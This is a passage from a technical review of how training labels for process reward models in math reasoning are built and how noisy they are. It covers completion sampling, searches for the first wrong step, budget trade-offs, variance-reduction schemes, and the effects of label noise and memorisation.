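Doubling N under the any-success rule halves the accuracy, because false positives become more common. Requiring two successes helps even at N = 8. In this example, exactly one success in eight completions is more likely from a wrong prefix (28%) than from a correct one (20%), so moving the search to later steps after a single success is a mistake.

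The same change would lower a full scan's accuracy from 46% to 16%, because all six correct prefixes would have to pass the stricter test. Zhang and colleagues found that higher thresholds made PRMs worse, but they labelled every step, so their finding may not carry over to a search. A good threshold also depends on the success rates. A threshold of five of 32 works well for correct prefixes with q = 0.3 but badly for those with q = 0.1.

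### EpicPRM's adaptive search

EpicPRM, the method in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, sets a separate threshold for each question. It first estimates the success rate from the question alone, then treats a prefix as wrong if its success rate is at most half that. To make the first estimate, it samples at least 16 completions and continues until 10 have succeeded. It uses the resulting number of completions, N, for the rest of the search. If the success rate from the question is 0.3, N is about 33. With 32 completions, a prefix would need at least five successes to avoid being treated as wrong, which is the rule in the last row of the table.

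The researchers also adjust where the search starts according to the question's difficulty. In 22,000 wrong solutions, they found that first errors came earlier on harder questions, so the first test is a quarter of the way through the solution on hard questions and three quarters of the way through on easy ones. If they located those errors by sampling, some of this pattern could be noise, since false negatives on hard questions also produce labels of 0 on early steps.

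Three methods for finding the first wrong step were compared on the same 800 wrong solutions by how many completions they used. The scan and the ordinary binary search used 48 completions per prefix, while the adaptive search used between 16 and 72.

| Method | Prefixes tested | Completions | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan from step 1 | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary search | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
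| Adaptive search | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

Binary search reduced the number of prefixes per solution from 5.3 to 3.3. This saving is much smaller than the comparison of NM with N log₂ M suggests, because the solutions averaged only ten steps and the scan evidently stopped early. Moving the starting point saved another 3% of the prefixes. Nearly all of the adaptive search's further saving came from using fewer completions on questions the model often solves. The savings also depend on the baseline, which used 48 completions per prefix. Scanning the same 4,204 prefixes with the usual eight would take about 34,000 completions, less than half of what the adaptive search used.

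So the starting point and the variable N mainly reduce the number of completions needed, while the relative threshold should reduce noise. EpicPRM also aims for more precision by weighting each completion by the logarithm of its perplexity instead of counting successes. Perplexity is higher for text to which the model assigned lower probability. Suppose four of eight completions succeed, with weights of 0.2 each, and four fail, with weights of 0.3 each. The estimate is then 0.8/2.0 = 0.4 instead of 0.5. The researchers argue that this removes chance from the count. But the completions are still a random sample, and with unlimited sampling the weighted fraction would converge to a value other than q.

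There is little direct evidence on the accuracy of EpicPRM's labels. The researchers compared their success ratio with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K, but they also used those steps to choose the cut-off of one half, so the comparison is not an independent test. As indirect evidence, a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM trained on EpicPRM's 50,000 labels reached an average F1 of 35.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 26.6 for the same model trained on the much larger *Math-Shepherd* data and 41.1 with PRM800K. These datasets differ in their solutions as well as their labels.

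### Searching where the model was unsure

*Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, AAAI 2026) replaces halving with a search guided by the model's uncertainty at each step, computed from its token probabilities. The method first tests the step where uncertainty rose most. If the success rate after that step is below the rate from the question alone, the method labels all earlier steps correct and that step and all later ones wrong. Otherwise it tests the step with the next largest rise.

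On 1,500 solutions, 1,040 of them wrong, this search took 1,498 tests, compared with 3,144 for EpicPRM's search. It also used 34% fewer completions and 40% fewer tokens. It stopped after an average of 1.3 to 1.5 tests, depending on which model wrote the solution. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that uncertainty is good at locating errors.

The low number of tests has other possible causes. Any prefix after the first error is likely to fail the test, so the search can stop immediately without having found the first error. If the error is in step 7 but uncertainty jumps most at step 10, steps 7 to 9 get labels of 1. The threshold is also strict, so a step that leaves the success rate unchanged still falls below the baseline about half the time by chance. Han and colleagues say they look for the most uncertain error rather than the first one, so the method saves computation but has no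 mechanism for reducing noise.

With the same 40,000 examples, PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed almost equally well on ProcessBench, with an average F1 of 40.3 for the uncertainty-driven labels and 40.7 for those from EpicPRM's halving search. Labels that placed the error at random gave 23.5. A PRM gets credit on ProcessBench only for finding the exact first error, so the uncertainty-driven search, which doesn't aim for that error, should be at a disadvantage. Either the most uncertain error is usually the first one, or the halving search misses the first error nearly as often as the uncertainty-driven search does.

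## Dividing a fixed budget between prefixes and completions

A budget of 8,000 completions is enough to label 1,000 prefixes with N = 8 or 8,000 prefixes with N = 1. The first option gives soft labels with a standard error of up to 0.18, while the second gives labels of only 0 or 1. The second can still produce a better training set, because a PRM learns from many similar prefixes and independent errors in their labels partly cancel.

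### The best N for an average

Take a group of m prefixes so alike that the PRM gives them all the same score. Under squared error, the best score is the group's average success rate. Let t be the variance of q within the group, and let s be the average of q(1 − q), the variance that a single completion adds. The average of the m soft labels has variance

(t + s/N)/m.

More completions per prefix shrink only the second term, while more prefixes shrink both. Suppose the success rates in the group average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so that t = 0.03 and s = 0.18. The variance is then 0.0000525 for 1,000 prefixes with N = 8, and exactly half that for 8,000 prefixes with N = 1. If only completions counted against the budget, N = 1 would always be at least as good as a larger N.

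But a new prefix costs something too, since a model has to write it and the PRM has to train on it. Let a be the cost of a prefix and b the cost of a completion. A budget B pays for m = B/(a + bN) prefixes, and the variance becomes

(t + s/N)(a + bN)/B = (at + bs + btN + as/N)/B.

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on N. Their sum is smallest when bt = as/N², which gives

N = √(as/(bt)).

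Suppose the same model writes ten-step solutions and completes their prefixes, and we measure compute in steps of generated text. Each solution supplies ten prefixes for ten steps, so a = 1. A completion averages 4.5 steps, so b = 4.5. With the values of s and t above, the best N is √1.33, or about 1.15. Using N = 8 instead would give 68% more variance for the same budget.

Now suppose a model with 70 billion parameters writes the solutions and one with 1.5 billion completes them, with compute proportional to model size. This gives a = 70 and b = 6.75, so the best N is 7.9. Using N = 1 would give 2.5 times the variance of the best N.

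The first calculation treats the ten prefixes of a solution as ten independent draws, although they share most of their text. Using only one prefix from each solution would give a = 10, and the best N would be about 4.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives the same square-root rule for a related problem, in which a model answers each of many prompts several times. There, a is the compute needed to read a new prompt and b is the compute needed to write an answer. The paper also uses worst-case error bounds to derive a rule for when the variances are unknown, N = (a/b)^(2/3). For the 70-billion-parameter example, this rule gives 4.8 instead of 7.9.

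A builder who can predict the success rates can vary N between prefixes. For a fixed total number of completions, the sum of the label variances is smallest when each prefix's share is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is its success rate. For two prefixes with success rates of 0.5 and 0.95 and a total of 16 completions, the best split is 11 and 5, which lowers the total variance by 13% compared with 8 each.

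Reinforcement learning researchers already divide their sampling budgets this way. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) predicts each problem's success rate from past attempts at it and at similar problems, then divides the next batch of attempts to minimise the variance of the training update. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training agents, applies the idea to prefixes and reports that predictions improve as the prefix gets longer.

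The builder has to fix N, the number of completions for a prefix, before seeing their outcomes. If sampling stops at the first success, for instance, the soft label averages 0.69 when the true success rate q is 0.5.

### Where averaging does not help

The derivation assumes that the labels are right on average and that the PRM averages them without overfitting to individual labels. Soft labels are right on average as estimates of q, but hard labels aren't, because their average rises with N.

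The argument also fails when a decision depends on a single label. Suppose a correct solution has ten steps, each with q = 0.6. The chance that at least one step gets a 0 is 99.4% at N = 1, compared with 0.7% at N = 8. At N = 1, a search for the first error would therefore go wrong on nearly all such solutions, and a filter that compares the first 0 with a judge's verdict would discard them. The PRM can't average out these errors because the search and the filter run before it is trained.

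Another limitation is that t depends on the PRM. If a better model can separate prefixes that a weaker one lumps together, less variance remains within each group and the best N is higher. The formula also ignores a benefit of using more prefixes, which is that they can add kinds of problem missing from the PRM's training data.

### One completion per prefix: copying the outcome

A solution's own ending is already one completion from each of its prefixes, as long as the same model plays both roles. Copying its final outcome, 1 or 0, to every step therefore gives soft labels with N = 1 and needs no further sampling. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) trains a model this way and shows why it learns success rates. If a prefix has success rate q and the model gives it the score f, the expected squared error against the outcome y is

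E[(f − y)²] = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on f, so the best score is q, even though no label ever equals q.

Labelling a ten-step solution with N = 8 takes as much generated text as writing 36 more solutions, so the same budget could instead produce 37 solutions, each with its final outcome copied to every step. At each step position, this gives 37 prefixes with one outcome each instead of one prefix with eight. With the values used above, the variance of a group average falls by a factor of about nine, though the PRM then has 37 times as much text to train on.

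Copying a solution's outcome to all its steps makes the individual labels crude. In the baker's rolls example, the two correct steps would each get a 0, whereas eight completions gave them 0.75 and 0.875. Steps in the same solution also share the same outcome, so their errors cancel only across solutions.

The training set must keep right and wrong solutions in their natural proportions. Suppose a model solves 80% of its problems and the builder discards right solutions until half of the remaining solutions are wrong. A prefix with q = 0.8 then has an average label of 0.5 instead of 0.8.

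Chen, He and colleagues (2025) compare copied outcomes with sampled labels in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*. Their model, BiRM, has two outputs, one for the correctness of the steps so far and one for the chance of future success. For the first, they used step labels from the language model DeepSeek-V3. For the second, they tried copied outcomes as well as hard and soft labels from eight completions per step. They describe copying as more data-efficient but less accurate.

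Copying outcomes reduced accuracy only slightly. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, best-of-512 on MATH-500 reached 61.1% with copied outcomes, 62.8% with hard labels and 63.4% with soft labels. On Gaokao2023, a set of Chinese exam questions outside the training data, the figures were 49.4%, 49.7% and 50.4%. With Llama3.1-8B, copied outcomes scored 1.4 points lower than soft labels on MATH-500 and about the same on Gaokao2023.

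Even the largest of these gaps, 2.3 points, is uncertain. Elsewhere the paper reports 63.0% on MATH-500 for what appears to be the same model with copied outcomes, which would reduce the gap to 0.4 points. The correctness output, which all three versions share, may also make the difference between the labels look smaller than it is. But the comparison favors the sampled labels by holding the number of solutions fixed and ignoring the compute used for the extra completions.

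### Experiments at equal cost

Chen and colleagues also ran a test with the amount of training data held roughly constant. They used copied outcomes and varied the number of problems and the number of solutions to each:

| Test | 15,000 problems × 8 solutions | 7,500 × 15 | 3,750 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, best-of-128 | 61.3% | 59.0% | 57.9% |
| MATH-500, best-of-512 | 61.2% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
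| Gaokao2023, best-of-128 | 46.4% | 45.4% | 43.4% |
| Gaokao2023, best-of-512 | 46.8% | 44.7% | 42.8% |

Choosing between more problems and more solutions per problem is a similar tradeoff, since a problem is a prefix with no steps yet and its solutions are the completions. Using more problems with fewer solutions each gave better results on every test. With all 15,000 problems, going from 8 to 15 solutions each raised all four scores, but 30 solutions did worse than 15 on three of the four. The researchers suspect that too many similar solutions led to overfitting. This comparison doesn't isolate label noise, because training on a quarter of the problems also exposes the PRM to less mathematics.

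Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) report a more direct experiment in *Rewarding Progress*. They trained a *process advantage verifier*, a PRM that scores how much a step changes the chance of success. To make the training data, they sampled seed solutions and then sampled completions from every prefix in them, varying the ratio of seed solutions to completions per prefix at several total dataset sizes. They tested each verifier by using it to guide a beam search, which extends many partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. The search used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to write the solutions and a beam of 128.

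Having more seed solutions than completions per prefix worked better with small budgets, while larger budgets favoured more completions per prefix than seed solutions. The main experiments used 20 completions per prefix, well above the usual 8, with over 300,000 labelled prefixes collected for each model.

The square-root rule does not predict this switch, because the rule does not depend on the budget B. The switch most likely happened because the supply of problems was fixed. The first few solutions to a problem contain mistakes that are new to the PRM, but later ones increasingly repeat them. As the dataset grows, adding a prefix therefore helps less, and making labels more precise becomes a better use of the budget. With plenty of unused problems, the switch might never happen.

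*Rewarding Progress* also reports that the choice of prefixes matters. It compares random seed solutions with a strategy that first looks for prefixes with high success rates, then finds the first step with no successes in a failed continuation. The second strategy did better, especially when there were few seed solutions. This strategy uses the budget first to search for prefixes, then to give each one a precise soft label with a large N.

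How they balanced the training data depends on that precision. They sampled equally from prefixes with soft labels below 0.5 and prefixes with soft labels of 0.5 or above. With N = 1, the two sets would be the prefixes whose only completion failed and those whose only completion succeeded, and balancing them would distort the averages, as in the 80% example. With N = 20, a prefix is usually placed in the correct set unless q is close to 0.5.

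### Borrowing completions from the next step

Sun and colleagues try to reduce the noise in estimates from the completions a builder already has. They start from the minimum-variance theorem described earlier, whose proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have. The bound is the inverse of the *Fisher information*, a measure of how much information the data contain about the unknown value. One completion carries information 1/(q(1 − q)), and N independent completions carry N times as much, so the bound is q(1 − q)/N. K/N already has this variance, so an unbiased estimate with lower variance would need other data.

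The next step of the solution can supply some. Let q′ be the success rate after it. If the completer writes the next step, some choices raise the success rate and others lower it, but the average of q′ over all of them is q, because every completion has to go through one of them. So the soft label after the next step is also an unbiased estimate of q, though a noisier one. The team's method, ComMCS (compound Monte Carlo sampling), takes a weighted average of the two:

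c × (soft label now) + (1 − c) × (soft label after the next step).

If v is the variance of q′ over the possible next steps, the variance of this combination is

c² q(1 − q)/N + (1 − c)² [E(q′(1 − q′))/N + v].

The two estimates come from separate completions, so their covariance is zero and the best weight for each is inversely proportional to its variance. Since E(q′(1 − q′)) equals q(1 − q) − v, the square bracket simplifies to q(1 − q)/N + v(1 − 1/N).

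If q = 0.5, N = 8 and v = 0.04, a typical next step moves the success rate by 0.2, and the variance is 0.031 for the current label and 0.066 for the next one. The best weight on the current label is c = 0.68, which gives a combined label with variance 0.021, the same as sampling 11.8 completions instead of 8. If 6 of 8 completions succeed now and 4 of 8 succeed after the next step, the combined label is 0.68 × 0.75 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.67. The variance can fall by at most half, which happens when the next step never changes the success rate (v = 0).

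Sun and colleagues claim a smaller gain than this, with 8 completions under ComMCS roughly matching 10 without it. One reason is that their procedure tries a short list of weights and stops at the first that seems to lower the variance, even if another would lower it more. In the example above, a weight of 0.9 would give the equivalent of 9.6 completions.

ComMCS also has to estimate the variances. It substitutes K/N for q and obtains v from the PRM, which is trained to predict a probability for each of the nine values 0, 1/8, …, 1. When K is 0 or 8, the estimated variance of the current label is zero, so no combination can have a lower one and the label stays unchanged. ComMCS therefore can't fix the label of a correct prefix whose eight completions all failed by chance. The weights also depend on the observed counts, so the proof of unbiasedness, which treats them as fixed, no longer strictly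 applies.

The calculation adds less than 1% to training time. To test the method, the team labelled solutions to MATH training problems, 15 per problem, with eight completions per step, and trained PRMs on 180,000 samples. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct as the base model, the results on MATH-500 were as follows:

| Weight c on the current label | Best-of-8 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-32 | Best-of-64 | Best-of-128 |
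|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no combination) | 21.0% | 23.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| 0.99 | 21.4% | 23.8% | 25.2% | 25.8% | 25.6% |
| 0.9 | 21.0% | 23.2% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Chosen for each label | 21.4% | 24.4% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 26.6% |

The gain from ComMCS (last row) is 0.4 to 2.2 points. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base model, the gain is smaller, between −0.2 and 1.2 points. In beam search on MATH-500, the gain is 0.8 points for the DeepSeek model and 1.4 points for the Qwen model.

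These gains are hard to attribute to lower variance, as the row for 0.99 shows. That weight reduces a label's variance by only about 2%, less than adding a fifth of a completion would, yet it produced 1.6 of the 2.2 points gained at best-of-32. Other settings had effects of a similar size. For example, the PRM without ComMCS gained a full point on the same test when the team changed the assumed spread of the next step's success rate. The variance formula is sound, but differences of one or two points on 500 problems, averaged over three random seeds, are weak evidence that using it produces better PRMs.

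### When the next step is not typical

ComMCS relies on the next step being an ordinary sample from the completer. Sun and colleagues approximately meet this condition by sampling their solutions from the model whose success rate they want to estimate. Many datasets don't meet it. For example, Ding and colleagues sample completions only for solutions with wrong final answers, where bad next steps are more common than in ordinary samples.

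The size of the resulting bias follows from the same quantities. Among solutions that end in failure, a next step with success rate q′ appears (1 − q′)/(1 − q) times as often as it otherwise would. The average of q′ is then

(q − q² − v)/(1 − q) = q − v/(1 − q).

In the example with q = 0.5 and v = 0.04, this is 0.42 instead of 0.5, and the combined label averages 0.47. The error in one label is small, and less than the sampling noise that ComMCS removes. But the error is always downward, so training on more failed solutions does not average it out.

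The damage is greatest just before the first error. If a correct step has q = 0.5 and the wrong step after it has a success rate of 0.05, giving the correct step a weight of 0.68 lowers its expected label to 0.36. In an example from the paper, the task is to find what number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. The solution's second step correctly names 3/2, but the solution goes on to calculate 15 and gives that as its answer. The estimated success rates after its first three steps are 0.317, 0.179 and 0. Combining the second and third with the same weight would lower the second step's label from 0.179 to 0.12.

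The condition also fails when one model writes the solutions and another completes them. If the writing model is weaker, its next steps tend to be worse than those the completing model would produce, so labels computed partly from those steps will be too low even if nobody selects solutions by outcome.

### Labels without completions

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, replace sampling with a question about probabilities: how much does a step raise the model's probability of the right answer, compared with wrong ones? Their score for step i, which they call CPMI, is

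[log p(A | problem, step i) − log p(A | problem)] − average over wrong answers W of [log p(W | problem, step i) − log p(W | problem)],

where A is the right answer. If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves that of every wrong one, it scores ln 2 + ln 2 = 1.39. If it doubles them all, it scores 0.

A PRM trained with the first bracket alone, which leaves out the wrong answers, ranked a correct step above a wrong one only 42% of the time on the MATH part of ProcessBench. That is worse than chance, and a PRM trained with the full score reached 76.5%. For each problem, the team sampled four wrong answers from the model, or altered the right answer if the model made too few mistakes. They averaged each score over four wordings of the prompt, then rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. A step with the median score gets a label of 0.5, so these labels are not estimates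 of q.

They labelled 80,000 *Math-Shepherd* solutions with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and, for comparison, labelled the same solutions with eight completions per step. The table shows results for 4-billion-parameter PRMs trained on each set of labels. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a correct step scores higher than a wrong one, and PRMBench is another test of step scores.

| Labels | Labelling time | Generated tokens | Ranking accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench |
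|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight completions | 1 | 1 | 75.9% | 27.7 | 38.8 |
| CPMI | 0.16 | 0.02 | 76.5% | 34.6 | 58.8 |
| Completions for the first step, CPMI for the rest | 0.30 | 0.18 | 76.6% | 36.8 | 60.7 |

CPMI thus took 84% less time and generated 98% fewer tokens. The time saving is smaller because the model still has to read each step with several candidate answers and prompt wordings. The hybrid in the last row is meant to address the noise in CPMI scores at the start of a solution, when the model is still far from an answer. This weakness should be greater on harder problems, where even a good early step may leave the final answer almost as hard to guess as before.

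Avoiding completions probably explains less of CPMI's accuracy gain than the table suggests. Much of the gain seems to come from measuring the change that a step makes, whereas a soft label measures the success rate after the step. Lee and colleagues also tested labels in the style of *Rewarding Progress*, which add the change in a second model's success fraction to the ordinary soft label. These labels still depend on completions and took 17% longer than ordinary soft labels, but they reached an F1 of 36.6 on ProcessBench, higher than CPMI alone. On PRMBench they scored 49.6, about halfway between ordinary soft labels and CPMI. CPMI's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs less computation.

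*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a reward model without step labels. The model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, and then judges each step and the solution as a whole. Reinforcement learning rewards only the verdict on the whole solution, on the theory that a model that checks the steps properly will judge the outcome correctly more often. At test time, the verdicts on the steps serve as the labels. The reward does not penalise a model that recognises a wrong final answer but attributes it to the wrong step.

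## What a reward model learns from noisy labels

A PRM receives only the prefix as input, not the completions behind its label, so it cannot distinguish a count that is low by chance from a low success rate. Over many similar prefixes, most of the sampling noise averages out. But a large model can also memorize individual prefixes, and then it fits the noise in their labels too.

### What each loss converges to

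Take a prefix with success rate q and soft label y = K/N. The cross-entropy is linear in y, so its average over repeated sampling is the same formula with q in place of y:

−q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r).

The derivative with respect to the score r is (r − q)/(r(1 − r)), which is zero only at r = q. For squared error, the formula for copied outcomes needs only a division by N in its second term:

(r − q)² + q(1 − q)/N,

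which is also lowest at r = q. For 100 prefixes with q = 0.5 and N = 8 that the PRM can't tell apart, the best score is their average label, which has a standard error of 0.018, compared with 0.18 for one label.

The two losses can still produce different PRMs in practice. Sun and colleagues trained a PRM with each loss for one pass over the data and used them to guide beam search on MATH-500. With a DeepSeek base model, cross-entropy reached 46.8% and squared error 42.6%. With a Qwen base model, squared error was slightly ahead, 56.0% to 55.2%.

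Neither loss depends on how many completions were used to estimate a label, so a label of 0.5 has the same effect whether it comes from 8 completions or 800. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the PRM's output, before the function that turns it into a probability, is r − y, the score minus the label. A label of 0.5 therefore gives a weak gradient only when the score is already close to 0.5. If the score is 0.9, a label of 0.5 gives a gradient four times as large as a label of 1 does. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025), which trains a PRM on soft labels with cross-entropy, suggests instead that labels near 0.5 are uncertain and naturally contribute weaker gradients.

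With hard labels, the same derivation gives a target of 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, which is the average hard label. For prefixes with q = 0.1 and N = 8, training moves the score towards 0.10 with soft labels and towards 0.57 with hard labels. Training on more of these prefixes with hard labels would only bring the score closer to 0.57.

Converting the score back to a success rate works only if all the prefixes in the group have the same q. Suppose half of them have q = 0 and half have q = 0.5. The average hard label is 0.498, and solving 1 − (1 − q)⁸ = 0.498 gives q = 0.083, although the true average is 0.25.

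Averaging can nevertheless make a PRM more accurate than its hard labels. If completions from a group of wrong prefixes succeed 5% of the time, 34% of the labels are 1. A PRM that learns this average scores every prefix in the group 0.34 and, with a cut-off of 0.5, rejects them all. But if completions succeed 10% of the time, 57% of the labels are 1, and the PRM accepts them all.

### Memorising one count

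Suppose a prefix has q = 0.5 but only 2 of its 8 completions succeed, so its soft label is 0.25. Two or fewer successes occur 14% of the time. The table compares a PRM that predicts the true rate with one that has memorised the label. The "new count" columns show the average loss on a new sample of eight completions from the same prefix.

| Score | Cross-entropy, recorded label | Cross-entropy, new count | Squared error, recorded label | Squared error, new count |
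|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true rate) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 (memorised) | 0.562 | 0.837 | 0 | 0.094 |

Memorising the label lowers the training loss by 0.13 but raises the loss on a new count by 0.14. The training loss is computed only from the recorded label, so training favours memorising whenever the model can do it.

A PRM that gives 100 similar prefixes the same score can't do it, because one low label moves their average by only 0.0025. To fit the label, the PRM has to treat this prefix differently from the others. Three conditions make that easier:

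- **A large model.** A PRM with billions of parameters can pick out a single prefix by its exact wording.
- **Repeated passes.** The first time a prefix comes up, the score cannot depend on its label, so the loss on each new batch is close to a fair test. From the second pass on, the PRM may remember the label.
- **Few distinct problems.** If the same problems keep coming back, the PRM can lower its loss by learning which ones have low labels. This is not quite the same as memorising noise, since several solutions to a problem may begin with nearly the same step and their counts then average out. But what the PRM learns about one problem's difficulty is of no use on a new problem.

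Many training sets have few distinct problems. Ding and colleagues built their 101,000 solutions from 7,500 questions, about 13 per question. The PRM in *From Static to Dynamic* learned from about 200,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH500, which together have fewer than 10,000 problems.

### Ten steps are not ten independent examples

The prefixes of a solution overlap, since they all start with the same problem and each contains every step of the one before it. If a labeller samples new completions at every step, the sampling errors are independent, but other errors are still correlated across steps. Suppose the completer in the baker's rolls example misreads the price as 3 dollars per roll half the time. Every correct prefix before the last step then loses about half its successes, and the labels are all low for the same reason.

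The formula for correlated completions also gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost when step errors within a solution are correlated. The VisualPRM data average 5.62 steps per solution. If the errors of any two steps in a solution had a correlation of 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), each solution's labels would carry as much information as 5.62/(1 + 4.62 × 0.5) = 1.7 independent labels. The 3.17 million labels would then be equivalent to about 960,000 independent ones.

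A well-known case of this problem comes from Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player on a full-sized board. AlphaGo's value network predicts the winner from a board position. It does the same job for Go that a PRM trained on success rates does for mathematics.

The team first trained the value network on complete games between people, labelling every position with the game's final result. Successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same label, so the network could memorise the results of the training games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million positions by having the program play itself, taking only one position from each game. Training on these positions gave errors of 0.226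 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

Both sets had about 30 million positions, so the number of positions can't explain the difference. At roughly 150 moves a game, the human positions came from only about 200,000 games. The two sets also differed in who was playing, which could affect how predictable the results were. The gap between training and test error, which fell from 0.18 to 0.008, is therefore better evidence than the test errors themselves.

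For PRMs, the closest equivalent is copying a solution's final outcome to all its steps, which gives every prefix the same lucky or unlucky label. Sampling eight new completions at each step should reduce the danger, because a PRM that recognises the solution still has to memorise a separate count for each step. AlphaGo's remedy, which here would mean using one prefix per solution, would cut the VisualPRM data from 3.17 million labels to 565,000.

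Combining counts across steps brings back some of the dependence between labels. When Sun and colleagues combine a step's count with the next one, neighbouring labels share a count. They also need covariance terms in their formula for combinations that reach further ahead, because the success rates at two later steps both depend on the steps that led to them.

### How far to trust a positive label

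*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* analyses which hard labels are most likely to mislead a PRM. It assumes that the number of successes K in N completions is binomial given the step's success rate q, and that q varies between steps according to a Beta(a, b) distribution. Given K successes, the distribution of q is then Beta(a + K, b + N − K).

The researchers call a step reliable if its q is at least some threshold τ. The *effective noise* of a label is the probability that the step is not reliable:

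η(K) = Pr(q < τ | K successes in N).

This always falls as K rises, because one more success multiplies the density of q by a factor proportional to q/(1 − q), which shifts probability from low success rates to high ones.

The analysis does not fix τ, a or b. The table uses N = 16, as in the VisualPRM data, with τ = 0.25 and a uniform prior (a = b = 1).

| Successes out of 16 | Soft label | Hard label | Effective noise |
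|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 1 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 43% |
| 6 | 0.38 | 1 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1% |

A prior that matches the VisualPRM data (an average success rate of 0.857, with no successes at about 3.5% of steps) changes these figures by only about three percentage points. The threshold matters much more, since setting τ = 0.05 reduces the effective noise of a single success from 95% to 21%.

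The effective noise is the chance that a step's success rate is low, not the chance that the step is wrong. On a hard problem, a correct step can have q = 0.1 and so count as unreliable at τ = 0.25. The paper's experiments suggest that this distinction matters. Changing single-success labels from 1 to 0 lowered the VisualProcessBench score from 65.1 to 64.3 for a PRM based on InternVL2.5-8B and from 65.6 to 65.3 for one based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although the change should have helped if 95% of those labels were wrong. Changing the labels with two successes as well lowered the scores to 63.0 and 62.7.

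To connect noise with training, the researchers suppose that each label is flipped with probability η. They calculate the average squared size of the gradient for an ideal model that gives the step a probability p of being labelled 1:

[(1 − 4η)p(1 − p) + η] × (squared length of the model's internal representation of the step).

They treat (1 − 4η)p(1 − p) as useful signal and η as noise, and conclude that doubtful positives contribute little except noise. But 1 − 4η is negative when η exceeds 0.25, as it does in every row of the table up to four successes, so the formula fails for the doubtful positives it is meant to explain. These labels can also be wrong in only one direction, so random flips in both directions model them poorly.

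Fisher information, the measure behind the minimum-variance result for K/N, gives a more sensible account of random flips. At p = 0.5, a label that flips with probability η carries (1 − 2η)² as much information as a clean one, which is 64% at η = 0.1, 25% at η = 0.25 and 4% at η = 0.4. So under this model too, very noisy labels are nearly worthless. Flips also move the PRM's target from p to (1 − 2η)p + η. With p = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the PRM converges to 0.82 instead of 0.9, and more data doesn't correct the error.

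### Training on part of the data

The same researchers tested how much of the VisualPRM data a PRM needs. They kept a random share of the solutions and trained for a single pass. For comparison, they also selected solutions with a formula, the Balanced-Information Score (BIS):

BIS = [s(1 − s) + 0.05] × R,

where s is the share of steps with a hard label of 1 and R is the average soft label of those steps. The score is high for solutions that contain both correct and wrong steps and whose correct steps usually lead to the right answer.

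In one of their examples, a ten-step solution looks for the zero of a linear function. The first four steps have soft labels of 0.875, 0.875, 0.9375 and 0.875. The fifth step contains an algebra mistake, and every label from there on is 0. With s = 0.4 and R = 0.89, the solution scores 0.26, while a solution whose completions all succeed at every step scores 0.05. If the four positive labels had averaged 0.125 (two successes in 16), the score would have been 0.036, lower than that of the solution with no failed completions.

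The table gives the F1 on VisualProcessBench. Without any training, the two base models score 52.3 and 49.7.

| Solutions kept | InternVL2.5-8B, random | InternVL2.5-8B, BIS | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 15% | 63.3 | 65.0 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| 35% | 63.5 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 65.7 |
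| 50% | 64.0 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| 100% | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 65.6 |

BIS beats random selection in all twelve comparisons, and by a wide margin for Qwen at 5%. It never beats the full dataset by more than 0.4 points, which is too small a lead to mean much, since Qwen's score with random selection drops by two points when the subset grows from 10% to 15%. In a best-of-16 test on four benchmarks, the InternVL PRM trained on the quarter of the data that BIS selected beat the one trained on the full dataset by 0.7 to 2 points.

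For InternVL, a random 5% of the solutions already gives most of the improvement over the base model. The researchers explain this with a bound on how far the trained model is from the best possible one:

C₁/√(number of independent labels) + C₂/√(number of updates).

Label noise makes the gradients noisier, which increases C₂. If the second term dominates, adding data helps little. The researchers therefore conclude that noisy gradients limit PRM training more than a lack of data does.

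The experiments are consistent with noisy gradients causing the plateau, but do not establish it. The bound is only an upper limit with unknown constants, and its derivation treats all steps as independent examples. Near-duplicate problems would produce the same plateau without any label noise. Relabelling the same solutions with 64 completions per step would test the explanation more directly. If noisy gradients are the limit, the plateau should rise for soft labels. Hard labels are less suitable for this test because a larger N also changes what they mean.

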